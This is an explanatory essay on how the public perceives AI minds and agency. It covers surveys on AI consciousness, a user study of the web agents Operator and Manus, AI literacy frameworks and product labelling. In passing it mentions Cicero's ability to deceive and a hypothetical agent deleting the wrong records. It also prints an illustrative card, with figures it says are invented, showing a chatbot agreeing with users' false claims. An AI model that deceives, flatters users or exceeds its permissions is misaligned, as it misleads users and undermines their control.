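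Ladak and colleagues suggest several other influences. One is how much harm a system could do. A self-driving car can kill someone, while Cicero can at worst betray an ally in a board game. Another is that when a complex system causes harm, it can be unclear which person is responsible, so people may blame whatever was closest to the event. People may also dislike machines making moral decisions and be harsher in judging those that do. The study did not test these explanations, and the amount of possible harm doesn't explain every case. The chatbots Wysa and Replika, which offer emotional support, also ranked high on moral agency, and both could harm a vulnerable user. But Sophia, a human-like robot that gives speeches, ranked high too, and it's harder to see what serious harm it could do.

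The car's rating matters because it was described as driving "with human supervision", and under the SAE scale a supervising driver must stay engaged. If people blame the car anyway, they may blame the driver or the manufacturer less than they should. The survey can't show whether they would, because participants weren't asked to divide the blame for an accident.

Perceived experience mattered about twice as much as perceived agency for ratings of moral patiency. Having a body may also matter, since the four highest-rated AI systems were Jennie, Sophia, the Tesla and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. Participants rated the river very low on agency and experience but high on moral patiency, which shows that people don't always think something needs a mind to deserve moral concern. Ladak and colleagues also checked whether participants objected to harming a robot only because they were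 thinking of its owners or developers, and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the results.

### How the wording changes the answers

The survey of 26 entities asked about goals and self-control without using the word "agency", which was sensible because people disagree about what it means. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about the minds of AI systems for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Among those asked which of eight capacities agency requires, 72% of the public but only 50% of the researchers chose free will, while 66% of each group chose intelligence.

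Only about 10% of each group thought AI systems probably had free will. Two people could therefore agree that a coding agent plans its work and pursues a goal but disagree about whether it has agency.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked when an AI system would be more likely than not to have each capacity. The table below shows the answers for six of the capacities.

| Capacity, as the survey defined it | Public: already in 2024 | Researchers: already in 2024 | Public: never | Researchers: never |
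|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: achieving goals in many environments | 59% | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Perceiving and being aware of the world | 25% | 41% | 18% | 2% |
| Subjective experience: experiences that feel like something | 18% | 17% | 24% | 12% |
| Free will: forming intentions and deciding freely | 10% | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Pleasure or pain | 6% | 11% | 47% | 21% |
| Emotions | 5% | 6% | 52% | 26% |

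The definition of intelligence is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's. Members of the public were more likely than researchers to say that AI systems already met it, but less likely to say that the systems could perceive the world. The two groups may have understood the words differently. Researchers may take "perceiving" to mean recognising objects in a photograph, which computers already do well, while other people may take it to mean conscious awareness.

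The effect of wording is clearer in the questions about feelings. Among the public, 18% thought AI systems could already have experiences that feel like something, but 6% thought they could already feel pleasure or pain. Some drop makes sense, because pain is one kind of experience that feels like something. But nearly half said AI would never feel pleasure or pain, twice as many as said it would never have subjective experience.

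Researchers' forecasts changed in the same way. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 but a 40% chance that AI would be able to suffer by then, even though the fuller definition of subjective experience in the first question mentioned pain. A headline about when researchers expect "conscious AI" could use either figure.

The median probability they gave for subjective experience in 2024 was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The researchers' average was 12%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the topic, so interest in AI consciousness probably didn't determine who answered. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) put similar questions to 67 experts, many of whom study the subject. Their median was 4.5% for 2025 and 50% for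 2050, but the paper warns that people who take the possibility seriously were probably overrepresented.

The public and researchers also draw different conclusions about an AI system's mind from what it can do. In the 2024 survey, 73% of the public who gave an opinion thought that an AI would need subjective experience to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, compared with 46% of researchers. For a fair judge, the figures were 65% and 35%. If an AI system did as well as a good therapist, many people could therefore take that as evidence of subjective experience, while most researchers would take it only as evidence of competence.

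### Expecting more ability is not perceiving more mind

People's beliefs about what AI will be able to do are separate from their ratings of its mind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the survey in October. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

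*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff surveyed had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. Experience with AI at work may be one reason. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

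Anthropic's staff are an unusual group and may have reasons to be optimistic about their employer's product, but academic experts also expect more from AI than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts judged 71 possible developments in AI. The experts consistently rated the developments as more likely than the public did.

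None of these answers shows whether people think AI has a mind. Someone could expect an AI system to win a Nobel Prize and still rate its capacity for pain at zero. We therefore can't infer from the rise in ability since 2024 how people would now answer the questions about agency and experience.

### Perceived and measured agency

We can't check whether people are right to rate AI systems below ants on agency, because the measures described earlier don't put ants and AI systems on the same scale. We can more easily check how people rank AI systems against each other. Participants in the 26-entity study thought AlphaZero and the Tesla had slightly more agency than ChatGPT. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated three similar systems, AlphaGo (a predecessor of AlphaZero), Waymo's self-driving car and ChatGPT-3.5.

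| Compared with ChatGPT | Public's view of agency | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game program | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Self-driving car | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |

The public ranked the car in line with most of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, but ranked the board-game program in line with only their rating for autonomy. People may have been impressed that AlphaZero plans brilliantly and beats the best human players, and given less weight to the fact that it can only play three games. The comparison is rough because Waymo's car, unlike the Tesla, needs no driver, and because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings are also judgements, though by specialists who considered each dimension separately.

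Sophia's rating is clearer evidence that people respond to something besides planning. People rated Sophia slightly higher in agency than ChatGPT, although its description mentioned only simple conversations, speeches, gestures and facial expressions. Its human appearance may have raised the rating. AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out, also rated slightly higher than ChatGPT, as most accounts of agency would predict.

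There is no agreed measure of experience to compare the public's ratings with. People may be right that ChatGPT feels no more than a rock does, but the survey is evidence only that they believe it.

### Descriptions instead of use

Participants in the 26-entity study didn't use the systems and were unfamiliar with many of them, so they probably relied heavily on the two-sentence descriptions they read. The descriptions presented Cicero as able to negotiate, cooperate and deceive, and ChatGPT as able to converse, answer questions and provide information. Participants might have rated ChatGPT higher for agency if they had read about it helping someone plan a wedding.

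Seeing a system at work can change how people rate its mind. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading just three prompts and its answers. Months of conversation might raise the ratings further, or lower them as users notice its mistakes.

The results also come from one country, and attitudes to AI differ between cultures. The descriptions are out of date too. The survey presented ChatGPT as a program that holds text conversations, but chatbots can now also run software and work through hundreds of steps towards a goal. Someone who knew this might rate ChatGPT's agency much higher than participants did, without rating its capacity to feel any higher.

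## Teaching the public to tell AI systems apart

Most people will never read a benchmark report, but many have to decide whether to trust an AI system with their email, money or homework. Knowing about AI in general doesn't help much with that decision. Someone who wants an AI system to sort out her inbox needs to know how well it does such work, whether it can send and delete messages or only draft them, whether it will ask before acting, and what evidence there is that it does what its users want.

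People need to know which AI system they are dealing with. The same model can run inside a homework helper that only writes text and inside an agent that can spend money. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so last year's review may describe a different system. Many copies of a model can also run at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one group of computers that holds conversations for a hundred virtual friends. Each user may think of their friend as an individual, but a fault in the model could affect all hundred.

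Many people have a much vaguer idea of AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, cite a British survey in which 85% of people had heard of AI, but a quarter of the 622 who described it treated it as another word for robots. The survey is older than ChatGPT, so the figure has probably changed. But people who picture a robot may worry about machines with guns and overlook a program that unfairly rejects job applications.

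The word "agent" doesn't make things much clearer. Lassiter and Bent point out that people use it for a system that calls on a software tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts over time. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents. According to its web summary (2026), 87 were marketed for condensing information or making recommendations, and only 31 for operating other software on the user's behalf. (Some did both.) The products include Spotify's AI DJ. A buyer can't tell from the label alone whether an "agent" chooses songs or books flights.

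### What users expected of two agents

Shome and colleagues then watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator and its rival Manus, agents that can control a web browser. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long session, each person tried two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and most people completed them reasonably well. They also liked the agents, giving them average usability scores of 69.8 to 90.6 out of 100, depending on the task.

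Even so, many participants didn't know how much to tell an agent or how far it would go. Shome and colleagues call the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling". Some people typed only the first step, meaning to give the next one later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed instructions because they thought they had to get everything right the first time. One participant expected to supply the material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself.

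People also misunderstood when to step in. Operator repeatedly asked users to "take over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. Some thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice that anything was wrong. Others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who don't know that websites sometimes block agents may keep waiting instead of trying a different site.

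In the study, the harm was mostly wasted time. It could be greater elsewhere, because an agent that misunderstands a request may buy a non-refundable ticket before the user notices. The study can't show how often such problems happen, because it was small and had no comparison group using chatbots, and the products have changed since.

The study also doesn't show that lessons would have prevented the mistakes. A clear error message might have helped more than a course. Shome and colleagues recommend that designers make agents ask about preferences, show their plans before acting and stop when they can't continue.

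### What schools will teach

The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is a framework for teaching about AI in primary and secondary schools. It lists 19 competences, each at three levels, and suggests a classroom activity for every level.

Some of the activities teach pupils how systems differ. In one, pupils direct a classmate, who plays a robot, to sort pictures of rubbish by fixed rules. They then explore how a system could use patterns in data to sort better. At the next level, they compare thermostats and traffic lights, which follow set rules, with translation programs, which learn from examples. In another activity, pupils examine a chatbot, a recommendation system and a route planner, and explain what information each one uses.

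The AILit Framework has much less about what systems may do by themselves. Its interactive version mentions that machines have "varying levels of autonomy, adaptiveness and accuracy", but none of the 19 competences mentions AI agents or involves finding out what a system can do without permission. The closest activity is a discussion of when human judgement should override a self-driving car. Advanced pupils also practise dividing a project between people and AI and setting checkpoints, which would help prepare them to work with an agent. A teacher could go further by comparing a chatbot that drafts an email with an agent that sends it.

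Other lessons are about AI in general. They teach pupils that AI is a non-human tool without authentic understanding, and that phrases such as "AI thinks" are misleading. Philosophers still disagree about whether a program could understand anything. Even if these lessons are right, they apply to every system, so they can't help a pupil choose between two systems.

More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft, according to Rowe's launch post of the same name (2026). Their comments are good evidence of what teachers and other specialists want from a framework, but not of what pupils will learn from it.

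PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it will assess. Students might have to choose the situations in which they would use a chatbot, judge whether AI made an image, or check a claim against other sources. The draft lists text generators, image generators, recommendation algorithms and voice assistants as AI systems the test may use, but not agents that carry out long tasks. A high score would therefore show that a student is good at judging what AI produces or selects for her, but not that she knows how much freedom a system has.

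Part of the test does suit the problems that Shome and colleagues found. Besides answering short questions, students will work in simulated apps and choose their own tools, because people's multiple-choice answers may differ from what they would do. Such a task could also check whether a student notices that an agent has stalled.

### Teaching adults and testing the lessons

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff enough AI literacy, considering what the staff already know and where they will use the systems. These measures could include teaching the differences between systems, but the article doesn't specify which differences matter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a weaker one, under which the Commission and national governments would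 encourage AI literacy, so employers may need to check the current text.

In a 2026 policy brief, the think tank interface argues that general knowledge of AI isn't enough, because what workers need to know depends on their jobs. It proposes three tiers of literacy, based on how people use AI and what the consequences could be. Under this approach, a clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy letters would presumably need less training than a manager who lets an agent approve refunds.

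The brief also states that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. A quiz at the end of a course wouldn't provide much evidence, since someone can remember that AI makes mistakes and still fail to notice one.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Suppose an employer picks 100 of its 200 staff at random to take a course. A month later, it gives all 200 an agent that stalls halfway through a task. If 60 of the trained staff and 40 of the untrained staff notice within five minutes, the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. The employer should also include an agent that works properly. If the trained staff interrupt that one more often too, the course may have made them more nervous without making them better at spotting a stalled agent.

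### Labels, grades and trust

Labels can reach people who will never take a course. The most detailed labels are model cards, in which developers describe what a model is for, how they trained it and where it may fail. Pupils review some model cards under the school framework. A card for a simple model may fit on a page or two, but AI companies' reports on their leading models can be hundreds of pages long. Researchers need that detail, but few people will read it before giving an agent access to their email.

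The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade the companies in areas such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+.

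These grades are easy to understand, but they apply to companies, not to individual products. A company's homework chatbot and its coding agent get the same grade, even though the agent can do more damage. The index is therefore more useful for deciding which companies need closer supervision than for choosing a product.

Labels may also change what people do without improving their understanding. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) report experimental evidence that how information about AI systems is disclosed affects whether people adopt them. But adoption alone doesn't show whether a label has helped.

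| | Right answers that people accept | Wrong answers that people accept |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 70% |
| Label A | 85% | 85% |
| Label B | 80% | 40% |

Label A makes people trust the system more but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Label B makes them much better at telling the two apart. If three quarters of the system's answers are right, people accept 70% of all answers whether they see label B or no label. Researchers who measured only how often people relied on the system would conclude that label A worked and label B had no effect.

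### Lessons from fridges and cars

The European Union's energy label for fridges shows a letter from A to G and the electricity used in a year. The letter allows for size, so a large fridge with a good letter can use more electricity than a small one with a worse letter. As appliances improved, many reached the top grade, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. In 2021 it went back to A to G for several kinds of appliance and made the grades stricter, so a fridge could drop several letters without using any more electricity.

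Car safety ratings have changed in a similar way. In 2005 Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, gave the Fiat Punto five stars for protecting adults. In 2017 it gave a car of largely the same design no stars, because the requirements had become much stricter. A buyer who saw the five stars without the year would have been misled.

AI labels would go out of date faster than fridge labels. ARC-AGI-3 stopped separating the leading models within about six months, and a company can change an AI product overnight, while a fridge stays the same after it is sold. An AI label should therefore give the version and test date, and expire when the version changes. People may still overlook the label, as journalists did when they compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses, even though the official results labelled the harnesses.

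### The same level on different ladders

A ladder of numbered levels is easier to remember than a profile. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, proposes seven levels for legal software, partly so that law firms can compare products and recognize sellers' exaggerated claims. This could work if everyone used the same ladder, but different fields have built their own. The table below compares level 4 on three of the ladders Eliot describes with level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale for software agents.

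| Ladder | What level 4 means |
|---|---|
| Cars | The car drives itself in certain conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. |
| Medical robots | The robot can make medical decisions, but a qualified doctor supervises it. |
| Ten levels of automation | The computer suggests one option. |
| Software agents | The agent works alone but asks when it is stuck or needs a decision confirmed. |

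Someone who has learned what level 4 means for cars might conclude that a level 4 medical robot needs no doctor.

Even on a single scale, the number leaves out important details. A passenger can't tell from a car's rating of 4 whether its permitted conditions exclude snow or certain roads. Eliot considers the car scale's allowance for such limits a strength, because a system can be autonomous in part of its field before it can handle all of it. But a passenger who remembers the 4 and forgets the conditions may expect too much of the car.

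A profile can include the conditions, but people have to be willing to read it. One compromise is a short card that describes every system under the same few headings, in everyday units. The systems, results and dates in the card below are invented for illustration.

| | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Answers questions | Writes and repairs programs | Carries passengers in one city |
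| Test result, with likely range | 91 of 100 everyday questions right (84–95%) | 140 of 200 repairs completed (63–76%) | 970 of 1,000 trips completed without help (96–98%) |
| What it can change | Only the text you see | Files on your computer | Where the car goes and how fast |
| What it does without asking | Replies to you | Edits files, but asks before deleting any | All the driving, except in snow |
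| Misconduct in tests | Agreed with a user's false claim in 12 of 300 tests (2–7%) | Opened forbidden files in 0 of 300 tests (the true rate could be up to 1%) | Broke a traffic rule on 3 of 1,000 trips (0.1–0.9%) |
| Who sets its limits | The company | The company, and you in the settings | The taxi company |
| Version and test date | 3.2, 5 October 2026 | 7.0, 12 November 2026 | 41, 20 September 2026 |

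The percentages aren't comparable across a row. The taxi's 97% isn't necessarily better than the agent's 70%, because a failed trip could injure someone, while a failed repair may waste only an hour. The ranges reflect only chance variation in the test results, and any of these systems could do worse in situations that the tests left out. The card has no total score because a total would hide the differences that a user most needs to see.

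Researchers would have to test whether people understand such a card. They could ask readers which of the systems might change a file while its user is at lunch. Some readers would probably take the coding agent's zero as proof that it never misbehaves, despite the note in brackets.

### The trouble with "autonomy"

The card describes what each system does without asking first, and avoids the word "autonomy". According to Krafft and colleagues, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that the public wrongly takes this word to mean that machines have free will and interests of their own. Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that talking about "the system" hides the choices of the people who design and use it.

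For example, a headline might say that an autonomous agent deleted a company's customer records, and readers could imagine that the agent rebelled. It would be more informative to write that the company let the agent delete records without approval, and the agent deleted the wrong ones. Readers would then know who could have prevented the mistake. This is especially important because people already tend to blame a self-driving car more than other AI systems, even when the car has a human supervisor.

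Researchers still need "autonomy" as a technical term, but people explaining AI systems to the public can usually name the action and the person who allowed it instead.

Descriptions that make AI sound less human can also mislead. An article in the technology magazine Stuff (2026) discusses two popular names for language models, "stochastic parrot" and "bag of words". Both are useful reminders that fluent text doesn't have to come from humanlike understanding. But the article argues that people who use agents also need a description that explains how these systems act. Someone who thinks of her agent as a bag of words may not expect it to take actions, such as emailing her boss.

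One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues came to see the agent as a kind of administrative assistant. This comparison is a better guide to what an agent can do, but a human assistant who couldn't get into an account would normally tell someone, whereas Operator froze. A plain description might have prepared users better than either comparison: "This program can open websites and fill in forms for you. You will sometimes need to sign in and then hand back control. It may get stuck without alerting you, so check on it every few minutes."
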